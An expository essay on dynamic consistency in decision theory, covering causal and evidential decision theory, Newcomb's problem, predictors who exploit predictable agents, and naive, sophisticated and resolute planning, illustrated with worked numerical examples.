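# Dynamic consistency and precommitment when other agents can predict and exploit you

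## Plans, predictors and the two decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Textbook cases often involve a single choice, but people, firms and computer programs mostly choose in sequences, settling on a plan and carrying it out later. An agent is dynamically consistent when a plan that is rational to choose at the start is also rational to carry out later. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the philosopher Schwarz describes this as a "rationally choosable plan" also being "rationally implementable".

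Agents familiarly fail this test because of temptation or changing tastes, but an agent whose tastes never change can also fail it if someone else predicts what it will do and acts on the prediction. In some of these cases, the two leading theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), recommend one action when the agent makes its plan and another when it has to act. An outsider who foresees the change can sometimes make money from it.

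### Trees and plans

A decision tree is a drawing of a sequence of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws one for Ulysses, who must sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that he will not want to leave. The tree starts with a choice he makes before the ship comes within earshot. On one branch, he has the crew tie him to the mast and gets home to Ithaca somewhat humiliated. On the other, he sails unrestrained and faces a second choice once he hears the song. He can stay on the island for good, or sail on and get home with his dignity intact.

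Each fork is a choice point, a moment when the agent must choose one of several acts. A plan (also called a "policy" or "strategy") specifies what to do at every choice point that may arise. Before he sets out, Ulysses likes the result of the plan "Sail unrestrained, then go home" best.

Decision trees are usually solved by backward induction, in which the agent predicts its later choices and treats those predictions as facts when it chooses earlier. Ulysses predicts that he will stay on the island if he reaches the second choice point. Sailing unrestrained therefore means life on the island, so he chooses the mast. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this method. One, called Decision-Tree Separability, is that the merits of an act at a choice point depend only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from there. What it might have had on a branch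 it has already passed is irrelevant. Anyone who wants an agent to stick to an old plan because it was the plan has to deny this assumption. The agent must also trust itself to choose rationally later, even at points it could reach only by a blunder. Gustafsson thinks this is too much to ask in general, and prefers arguments built on trees where the recommended act ends the sequence at once, because these need only a weaker form of self-trust.

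### Chance, evidence and expected utility

Most trees also have forks where the world, not the agent, determines what happens next. To handle these, the agent needs a way to value gambles, and the standard one is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The examples below use dollars for utility, which is harmless as long as the agent cares equally about every extra dollar.

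Suppose a concert-goer would pay $100 to hear an open-air concert on a dry evening and nothing to hear it in the rain, and she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. A ticket costs $30 today. It will cost $35 tomorrow, but by then she will have seen a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the evening turns out dry or wet. Buying today has an expected utility of 0.5 × $100 − $30 = $20.

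If she waits, what she should do tomorrow depends on the forecast, so the tree has a choice point after each of the two forecasts, and a plan must cover both. The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation. When an agent becomes certain of something, it replaces each of its old probabilities with the old probability conditional on what it has learned. The probability of S conditional on A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A). A dry evening with a correct forecast has probability 0.4, and a forecast of dry weather has probability 0.5, so after hearing that forecast she should be 80% confident of a dry evening. A ticket is then worth 0.8 × $100 − $35 = $45 to her. After a forecast of rain, the same calculation gives −$15, so she keeps her money. Today, waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × $45 + 0.5 × $0 = $22.50, which is more than $20.

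So her best plan is to wait and to buy only if the forecast is dry. Whichever forecast she hears tomorrow, she will have no reason to change that plan. Planning ahead and choosing on the spot lead to the same choice here, as they do in most decisions.

### What "if I do it" means

Calculating expected utility requires the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and the two theories disagree about how to interpret that "if". The probabilities have to vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts with a student who overlooks this. He decides not to study for an exam because studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, forgetting that studying makes passing more likely. An obvious way to make the probabilities vary with the act is to use conditional probabilities, P(pass | study) for one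 option and P(pass | don't study) for the other.

This leads the student to study. But a conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss becomes more likely to land heads too, though the first toss did nothing to the second. Similarly, an agent's act can be evidence for facts that the act cannot affect.

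EDT accepts that and keeps the conditional probabilities. Writing *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome, u for utility and Σ for the sum over all possible outcomes:

EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

CDT replaces them with the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to perform the act:

CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* if *a* were done) × u(*o*)

Brian Skyrms gave a recipe for working out the second formula. List the possible ways *K* that everything beyond the agent's influence might stand. Within each *K*, calculate the act's expected utility in the ordinary way. Then average the results, weighting each by the probability the agent gives to that *K* at present:

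CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*K*) × [ Σ P(*o* | *K* and *a*) × u(*o*) ]

CDT differs from EDT only in that the weights P(*K*) are the same for every act. In CDT, an act can change the probabilities only of its own effects. Other versions of CDT use causal graphs or probabilities of conditionals, and they lead to the same choices in standard cases. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the distinction between the two theories in 1978, described EDT as measuring an act's value as news and CDT as measuring its efficacy in getting what the agent wants.

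Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state in *Functional Decision Theory* that the two theories must agree whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. The exam meets this condition. They also point out that EDT's formula divides by the probability of the act, so it is undefined for an act that the agent is certain it will not perform.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right about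 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an agent who follows EDT, the choice is strong evidence about what the closed box holds. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) writes out the arithmetic:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

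Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it with a far less accurate predictor. In a 1974 guest contribution to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick reported that many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem had worked out that one-boxing has the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005.

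An agent who follows CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so the choice can't affect what is in the closed box. The probability *p* that the box is full is therefore the same for both options. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The dominance argument supports the same choice without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and the argument's premise is that nobody should choose a dominated act. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because the lower row of the table is better than the upper by $1,000 in each column.

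A follower of CDT who takes both boxes expects the predictor to have foreseen this. An agent that is nearly sure it will take both boxes should also be nearly 99% sure that the closed box is empty, which puts *p* at about 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth about $11,000 by CDT's formula, as it is on EDT. The theories differ over the value of one-boxing, which the agent is not going to do. One-boxing is worth $990,000 on EDT but only about $10,000 on CDT for this agent, because the box is probably empty and leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill it.

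Dominance depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the columns are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither choice dominates. The argument therefore needs columns that are in some sense independent of the act, and the dispute is over which sense. Several of the letter-writers held that the columns must be independent in probability, which the original ones are not. Nozick replied with the case of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also brings a leaning towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but becomes a baseball player because that would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing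 the son does now can alter who his father was. But Nozick conceded that a clear case cannot by itself settle a hard one that resembles it, because whatever makes the second case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking two.

### Who can predict whom

Newcomb's predictor is often described as a superhuman being or a visitor from another planet, which makes the problem easy to dismiss. Weaker predictors are common, but a good record is not enough to make a forecaster one of them. The forecast must track the choice, so that people who choose differently face different forecasts. According to Slate, given how the readers' letters divided, someone with no special gifts could be right more than 70% of the time by forecasting one-boxing for everybody. But that forecaster would fill every closed box, so the agent's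 choice would be no evidence about the contents. EDT would then favour taking both boxes, as CDT does, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000.

People's habits make them partly predictable. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where most people fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program that predicts people's moves from their past ones had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Even a small bias is worth exploiting. If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With a dollar staked on each round, the opponent's average profit is 25 cents a round.

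Computer programs can be far more transparent. Anyone who has a deterministic program's source code and knows its inputs can run a copy to see what it will do, however subtle its reasoning. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the same holds in principle, though not with present technology, for any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since someone could emulate it atom by atom. An agent that chose by flipping a coin the predictor cannot foresee would be harder to predict, and statements of these problems usually address this case explicitly. In Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it forecasts that the agent will choose at random.

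One agent's choice can serve as a prediction of another's even if neither is trying to predict anything. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, two people who reason exactly alike are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Defecting dominates, but each player's choice is excellent evidence of what the other has done.

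In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only gives money away. A follower of CDT who expects an empty box would not pay more than $1,000 to play, so the predictor cannot use the game to exploit anyone. But someone who can predict a choice can also design offers around it. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a seller with modest forecasting skill can get a CDT buyer to accept a purchase that loses money on average. Their point about incentives applies more widely, since anyone who can profit from prediction has a reason to look for predictable agents.

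A predictor also changes the decision tree. In the concert example, the chance of a dry forecast is the same whatever the concert-goer plans to do, but a predictor's move varies with the agent's act even though it comes first. An agent that can settle in advance what it will do can therefore influence which branch it ends up on, but it loses that influence once the prediction is made, even though it has not yet acted.

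## Dynamic consistency, and three ways of treating one's own plan

An agent that faces a predictor can rank its options one way before the prediction and another way after it. Whether this counts as dynamic inconsistency depends on what one compares. Schwarz compares an imaginary choice among all available complete plans with the real choices, in which the agent reaches the choice points one by one and picks a single act at each. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it in the imaginary choice. It is rationally implementable if, at every choice point, the agent could rationally pick what the plan prescribes there. Dynamic consistency requires every choosable plan to be implementable.

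Schwarz considers only ideally rational agents who keep the same basic desires and learn nothing relevant about the world between choices, so neither temptation nor new information can excuse a failure. The choice from a list of plans remains hypothetical, and some theorists would say nobody ever makes such a choice. *Are Plans Necessary?* (McDermott 2008) describes classical decision theory as counting only the acts an agent can perform now as options. McDermott also considers the alternative, that options are generally plans that extend into the future.

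Most authors use a weaker principle, which requires that if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable once the agent has carried out the earlier part. The principle applies whether or not the agent had good reason to take the earlier steps. Schwarz finds its popularity puzzling, because it is unclear why anyone should care how an agent would feel halfway through a plan that it would be irrational to start.

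In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz presents a case in which one of the two principles fails and the other holds. An agent can go through a left-hand door, to a room with $7 in a transparent box, or a right-hand door, to a room with a black box and a white box, of which it may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two it would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. Suppose the agent follows CDT, is sure it will go left, and has no idea which box it would take on the right. The plans "right, then black" and "right, then white" are each worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But the single act of going right is worth $10, because whichever box the agent then took would be the full one. The best plan therefore starts with an act that is not the best act. The continuation principle still holds, since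 an agent already in the left-hand room can do no better than take the $7.

### Tastes, equilibria and separability

Newcomb's problem suggests that stable tastes do not guarantee dynamic consistency, and they aren't strictly necessary for it either. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which an agent's tastes change but it never revises its plan, so an observer could describe it as having had one set of tastes all along.

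Subgame perfection is a different idea that comes from game theory. A set of plans, one for each player, is subgame-perfect if no player could gain by departing from their own plan at any point in the tree, including points that play never reaches. An agent whose preferences will shift can treat its later selves as the other players and look for a plan with this property. In a finite tree, backward induction will find one. This guarantees only that the later selves will follow the plan. The agent may have much preferred another plan at the start, in which case it is dynamically inconsistent even though it never breaks the plan it settles on.

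Gustafsson assumes separability, which Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, defines as the requirement that the best plan for any part of a decision tree not depend on the rest of the tree. Much of the dispute below is about whether to accept this assumption.

An agent who maximises expected utility and conditionalises on what it learns satisfies both requirements in ordinary trees. To see why, let *A* be a piece of news the agent might receive, *e* a fully detailed way the world might be, and *c* what the plan pays if the world is that way:

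Expected utility of a plan = Σ P(*A*) × [ Σ P(*e* | *A*) × u(*c*) ]

The bracket is the expected utility of what the plan prescribes after the news *A*, calculated with the probabilities the agent will have by then. No bracket depends on any other, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each bracket separately. When the news arrives, the agent will maximise the bracket for that news, just as the plan already did. This is why the concert-goer had no reason to change her mind after the forecast.

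However, the argument rests on the unstated assumption that the weights P(*A*) stay the same whatever the plan prescribes. When a predictor's move depends on the plan, a plan that makes one bracket smaller may also make a good branch more likely, so an agent that maximises every bracket can still miss the best total.

### Where inconsistency comes from

Shefrin (2025) notes that people show dynamic inconsistency both when they keep putting off a task and when they plan which risks to accept and then change their minds as events unfold. Economists have traced these to separate causes. The literature on delay goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which describes a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. Because the weights depend on distance from the present, they shift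 as the days pass, and the division that looked best at first may no longer look best.

Strotz separated a date's distance from the present from other reasons the date can matter. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason stays the same as the day approaches, while a weight that depends on distance changes. Strotz proved that a person who keeps re-evaluating will confirm the original plan only if the weight on a date *t* days off has the form *k*ᵗ for some constant *k*, which is discounting at a constant rate. How a person divides goods between two future dates depends only on the ratio of the dates' weights, and with a constant rate that ratio is the same however near the dates are. In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance seen from 1957 as they had from 1956. With any other pattern, the ratio will change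 at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments in which people and other animals prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it gets close.

Preferences that violate expected utility can produce a reversal without any delay. The usual example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which Siniscalchi (2010) turns into a decision tree in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, the agent wins a prize, say $60. If it isn't, the agent learns only that it isn't green, and must then bet on amber or blue for the same $60.

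Suppose the agent considers every possible mix of blue and green and values each bet at its worst-case expected payoff. In advance, the plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, which has a probability of exactly 2/3, so the plan is worth $40. The plan to bet on amber wins if the ball is amber or green, but it is worth only $20 because there may be no green balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue. Then it hears that the ball is not green. The probability of amber could now be anything from 1/3 (if all 60 unknown balls are blue) to 1 (if none are). In the worst case, a bet on amber is still worth $20, while a bet on blue is worth nothing. The agent switches to amber, even though it did not discount the future and updated each probability correctly.

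Rebuilding one's range of probabilities can have a similar effect. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) gives the example of an agent who thinks the probability of, say, high demand lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent expects a signal that appears 80% of the time if demand is high and 20% of the time if it is low. If the signal appears, updating both ends of the range gives roughly 0.63 to 0.90. A risky option that pays 1 if demand is high and −1 if it is low then has a worst-case value of about 0.26, so the agent plans to take a safe 0.3 instead. But many organisations re-estimate when data come in and draw a fresh range around the new central figure, which here is 0.8. If the fresh range is 0.7 to 0.9, the risky option has a worst-case value of 0.4, and the organisation takes it despite its plan.

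Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described a repair for worst-case reasoning in 2003, and *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) applies it to statistics. The repair requires the set of probability distributions to be "rectangular". Roughly, if one distribution in the set gives a probability to the news, and another gives probabilities to what follows the news, then the set must also contain the distribution that combines them. The worst case for the whole plan is then built from the worst cases after each piece of news, and the conflict disappears. In the urn, though, the repair makes the agent consistent by adding a distribution that it knows to be false. One distribution in the original set gives green a probability of 2/3, and another gives amber a probability of 1/3 once green is ruled out. Combining them gives amber an overall probability of 1/9, or 10 balls in 90, when the agent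 knows there are 30.

Forgetting can also make an agent depart from its plan, because an agent that cannot tell which choice point it has reached may calculate differently there than it did beforehand. The remaining source of failure is a change in what the agent's act causes or indicates. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows CDT has good reason to decide on one-boxing before the prediction is made, but no reason to take only one box afterward. An agent that follows EDT can also change its mind if it sees what is in the closed box before choosing, because its choice is then no longer evidence about the contents.

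### Does consistency require expected utility?

Expected utility gives an agent both consistency and separability, and Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that nothing else could. He assumed that an agent judges acts only by their consequences, and that it behaves in any part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. From this he derived the independence axiom, under which the ranking of two gambles does not depend on a component they share, and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, a similar condition for events whose probabilities are not given. When he added a continuity assumption, that small changes in probability do not cause jumps in behaviour, he obtained the whole of expected utility theory.

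In the urn example, let *x* be the payoff on green. Consistency requires the agent to rank the plans "bet on amber" and "bet on blue" in advance as it will rank the two bets later. Separability requires the later ranking to ignore *x*, because green has been ruled out by then. Together, they require the advance ranking to ignore *x* too. But the worst-case agent's advance ranking depends on *x*. When *x* is $60, the agent prefers the blue plan, by $40 to $20, and when *x* is zero, it prefers the amber plan, by $20 to $0. Many of the people Ellsberg tested had preferences like these, so they have to give up either consistency or separability.

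In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen examines the argument and highlights Hammond's remark that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to what the agent ends up with. Hammond later restated the result in terms of regret. In every tree, an agent can avoid consequences it could predictably regret if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

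Mark Machina replied that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he defended agents for whom a risk they have already borne still counts. An agent that rejects independence does so because its value for a payoff on one branch depends on the payoffs on other branches, and it would be odd for that dependence to vanish as soon as one branch drops out. Such an agent should keep using its original preferences and include the payoffs it would have received on the branches that didn't occur. After hearing that the ball is not green, it still includes the $60 it would have won on green, so it values the blue plan at $40 and the amber plan at $20, as before, and bets on blue as planned.

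Machina's best-known illustration is a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. After the toss, the child who lost points out that their mother prefers tossing to handing it over, and asks for another toss. She reasonably refuses because the child has already had a fair chance, so her reason depends on an outcome that was possible before the toss but no longer is.

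One can answer that the mother's case involves two different outcomes, getting the treat after a fair toss and getting it without one. Schwarz notes that many people have made the general point that apparent violations of expected utility theory disappear if one describes the outcomes finely enough. The mother then satisfies separability. But if any feature of the past can be part of an outcome's description, separability rules out very little, and Hammond's theorem becomes a much weaker argument against people like Ellsberg's subjects.

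Jaffray also stresses a practical problem with giving up separability, which is that backward induction no longer works. An agent may then have to compare all the plans directly, and even trees of moderate size can have too many. None of this affects the theorem, but it shows that consistency alone does not lead to expected utility and that the result also depends substantially on separability. A CDT agent that takes both boxes relies on a similar assumption, since it treats what the predictor would have done in other circumstances as irrelevant to its current choice.

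### Rules that look worse after the data

Statisticians face a version of this problem when they choose a rule before seeing the data. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine minimax regret, a popular way of choosing one. Suppose a health authority will run a trial and then pick one of two treatments. Its regret is the gap between the success rate of the better treatment and the success rate it can expect from its rule. For each rule, it finds the pair of true success rates that would make its regret largest, and it adopts the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

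If a fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment, the best rule by this standard is to choose the treatment with the highest score, where the score is the number of successes minus half the number of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients received the old treatment and 550 recovered, while 100 received the new one and 99 recovered. The old treatment scores 550 − 500 = 50 and the new one scores 99 − 50 = 49. The rule therefore selects the old treatment, with a 55% success rate, over the new one, with 99%.

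Lim and Park ask what someone would have to believe to go along with this after seeing the results. A minimax-regret rule is always the best response to some "least favourable" set of prior beliefs. They prove that, in this case, anyone with such beliefs is certain that the two success rates differ by a fixed amount, which is about 2.3 percentage points for a trial of this size. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2, so almost nobody would hold on to those beliefs.

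Fair coin tosses would practically never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, so this example is a stress test. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 observations and found that the rule sometimes kept the old treatment when an ordinary significance test favoured the new one, especially with success rates close to 0 or 1. They find the same trouble when a policymaker has estimates of a policy's effect from two locations, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect at home may differ from the true effect in the first location by up to 2, and from that in the second by up to 1. The estimates are 5 and −0.05. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study because it is less relevant, and rejects the policy because the second estimate is below zero. Yet the first study still indicates a positive effect of 1.04 after subtracting 2 for the difference between locations and 1.96 for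 sampling error.

Calling these rules inconsistent requires a standard for judging them after the data arrive, which minimax regret does not provide. If the authority starts with every possible set of beliefs and updates them all, it typically ends up with every possible set of beliefs again and has learned nothing. Lim and Park's verdict therefore rests on what a reasonable researcher would find convincing. In their solution, the researcher first decides how to judge the evidence once it is in, then assigns probabilities to the results the study might produce and picks the rule that does best given both. This rule never prescribes anything the researcher will want to overturn, but the researcher must be willing to put probabilities on the data.

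### One trade, three agents

Lim and Park call their researcher sophisticated, a term for one of three ways of treating one's own plan. Strotz described naive and sophisticated choice without using those names, and Hammond developed the distinction in a 1976 paper on changing tastes. McClennen added the third, resolute choice, in 1990.

At each choice point, a naive agent adopts whichever plan looks best at the moment and takes its first step, without asking whether it will keep to the rest. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) says that such an agent "does not realize the time-inconsistency". A sophisticated agent forecasts its later choices and picks what Strotz calls "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". A resolute agent chooses the plan that is best at the start and carries it out because it chose it, even when a fresh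 evaluation would favour something else.

Suppose an agent halves the value of anything that is not immediate, however long the wait. It holds a claim to $100 payable on day 10. A trader offers to exchange this for a claim to $150 payable on day 11, and to reverse the exchange later if asked. Each exchange costs $1.

On day 0, both payments are in the future. The agent values the $150 at $75 and the $100 at $50, so it wants to swap. On day 10, the $100 would be immediate and worth its full $100, while the $150 is a day away and still worth $75, so the agent wants to swap back. Its discounting violates Strotz's condition because on day 0 it gives days 10 and 11 equal weight, but on day 10 it gives day 11 half the weight of day 10. An agent that took 10% off for every day of waiting would never switch, because on both days it would value $150 on day 11 the same as $135 on day 10.

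| | Day 0 | Day 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays $1 for the $150 claim | Pays $1 to swap back | $100 on day 10, minus $2 |
| Sophisticated | Declines the swap | Collects | $100 on day 10 |
| Sophisticated, with a lock for sale | Swaps and buys the lock | Cannot swap back | $150 on day 11, minus $1 and the price of the lock |
| Resolute | Pays $1 for the $150 claim | Keeps it | $150 on day 11, minus $1 |

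The naive agent ends up with its original claim and $2 less, a sure loss. The trader took no risk and needed to know only how the agent discounts. The trader could have charged almost $25 per exchange, because the agent thinks it gains $25 each time. The main objection to naive choice is that the agent is wrong about what it will do later. On day 0 it pays for $150 that it will never collect, although it could have predicted this from its own preferences. Strotz called such people "spendthrifts". He saw nothing obviously irrational in being at odds with one's future self, but he thought a rational person would take the conflict into account.

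The sophisticated agent foresees that it would swap back, paying $1 now and another $1 on day 10 for nothing, so it declines the first exchange. If someone sells a lock that makes the first exchange irreversible, the agent can swap and keep the $150. That plan is worth $75 − $1 = $74 on day 0, compared with $50 for doing nothing, so the agent would pay up to $24 for the lock.

### Choosing against one's later selves

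Economists often treat sophisticated choice as a game. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) models it with two players, Agent 1 and Agent 2, who are the same person in different periods. Agent 1 moves first, and its choice determines which options Agent 2 will have. Agent 1 knows what Agent 2 prefers and chooses accordingly. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

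Strotz took the idea of separate selves seriously, and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest controls the money, and each year the eldest dies. Whoever is in charge may tie up the funds in a trust, or favour the brothers he likes while he can. Siniscalchi objects that this picture abandons the ordinary idea of a person as a single agent, and doesn't explain what it means for one individual to plan consistently. He shows that sophistication can be defined by a person's initial preferences alone, provided that these rank whole decision trees. The agent in the trading example would reveal its sophistication on day 0 by being willing to pay for an irreversible exchange but not for a reversible one.

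The main objection to sophisticated choice is that it can lead an agent to a plan that is worse than another available plan whatever happens. The discounting example doesn't quite show this, since the agent does get what it wants on day 10. Jaffray gives a clearer case, using a fair coin and an Ellsberg urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes betting on unknown proportions. The agent can go Down, which pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow. The coin cancels the effect of the unknown mix, so the chance of winning the $100 is exactly 1/3.

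The agent can instead go Up and see the coin land before betting. It may then bet on red to win $100, or take $2 and bet on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails) to win $100. Going Up and always choosing the $2 option pays $1 more than going Down, however the coin and the ball turn out. But after heads, the $2 option is a bet on black, whose probability is unknown, so the agent will prefer red. After tails, it will prefer red to yellow for the same reason. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red, so it values Up at a 1/3 chance of $100. It goes Down, which offers the same chance plus $1.

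An agent like this may also pay to stay ignorant. In Siniscalchi's urn, the agent values the chance to bet on blue before learning whether the ball is green at $40. If it hears the news first, it will bet on amber, a prospect it values in advance at only $20. It would therefore give up as much as $20 to avoid free information. Siniscalchi thinks this is less strange than it sounds, because the news itself does no harm and the agent only wants to avoid being free to choose amber after hearing it.

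### Why the later self should cooperate

The resolute agent avoids all these losses. It pays the trader once, keeps the claim and collects $150. In Jaffray's tree it goes Up, takes the $2 options and finishes $1 ahead of the sophisticated agent. It does this by dropping separability, because on day 10 it gives weight to a plan that an agent evaluating its options afresh would ignore.

The main objection to resolute choice is that the agent seems to have no reason to stick to its plan. On day 10 it could swap back and have $99 at once, but it keeps a claim that it values at $75. By its standards at that moment, it is giving up $24. Strotz thought it irrational to obey a plan merely because it once looked best. Jaffray asks, "Why should the Selves cooperate?", and observes that sophisticated choice is the game-theoretic solution when they don't. McClennen thought an agent could reach a cooperative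 arrangement between its present self and its later ones. Jaffray adds that this might be easier than cooperation between strangers, because the selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

The selves can cooperate without letting the earliest one dictate everything. Jaffray considers a much weaker agreement, in which each self promises to choose only acts that belong to some undominated plan and otherwise does as it likes. An agent that keeps this promise never falls for a money pump (a series of trades that brings it back to where it started, minus a fee) or pays to avoid information. In the trading example, the promise is enough to save the $150. Swapping and then swapping back leaves the agent with $98, when doing nothing would have brought $100 on the same day, so the day-10 self cannot swap back without breaking the promise.

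Jaffray also shows that the weak agreement sometimes fails. In a larger tree, each self can pick an act that belongs to some undominated plan, yet the acts together can form a dominated one. To prevent this, the selves must coordinate on a single plan, which is a stricter requirement on each of them. In the trading example, even the weak agreement costs the day-10 self the full $24, because plans are compared with an option that this self lost on day 0.

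## Where causal decision theory departs from its earlier plan

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, though before the prediction it would have paid to make itself take only one. Suppose the predictor scans the agent at noon, then either puts $1 million in the closed box or leaves it empty. At eleven o'clock, someone offers the agent a device that will force it to take only the closed box. The scan will detect the device, so buying it would cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $990,000 with the device and about $11,000 without it, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the device. At one o'clock, the device can no longer affect what is in the box, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of it.

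According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, most decision theorists don't consider this an objection to CDT. The agent loses its influence over the closed box at noon, so a theory that evaluates acts by their effects should recommend different acts before and after that. Other cases are harder to defend, because the agent has no comparable loss of influence between its choices.

### Betting on the predictor

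The philosopher Arif Ahmed presented a case called Newcomb Insurance in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After taking one box or both, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

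| Plan | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent works backward from the bet. By then it will know how many boxes it took. If it trusts the predictor to be right with probability *R*, a bet on "right" has this value:

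*R* × $25 − (1 − *R*) × $75 = *R* × $100 − $75

This is a gain whenever *R* is above 0.75. With a 90% accurate predictor, a bet on "right" gains $15 on average and a bet on "wrong" loses $15. The agent will therefore bet on "right" whichever boxes it takes, and it can allow for this when it chooses them. Taking both will bring $25 for certain. Taking one will bring $125 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and −$75 if not. This averages more than $25 if the agent thinks a one-boxing forecast is more likely than not, so it then takes one box. If it thinks that forecast is less likely than not, it takes both.

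Either way, another plan would have paid $50 more whatever the predictor had forecast. "Take both, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "take one, bet right" in each column, and "take one, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "take both, bet right". This is awkward for anyone who defends two-boxing by saying that a one-boxer could have had another $1,000 whatever was in the closed box. EDT is open to the same criticism, since its followers take one box and bet on "right". Neal (2026) explains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Ahmed's point was that if "you could have done better" counts against both theories, it is no reason to prefer CDT.

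Schwarz, who defends a form of CDT, replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent should choose the best option currently available to it. When it chooses between taking one box and taking both, it cannot yet place the bet, so it should treat the later bet like another agent's act. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. An agent that has taken one box may think it should have taken both so that it could now bet on "wrong" and make $175, but if it had taken both, it would still be betting on "right".

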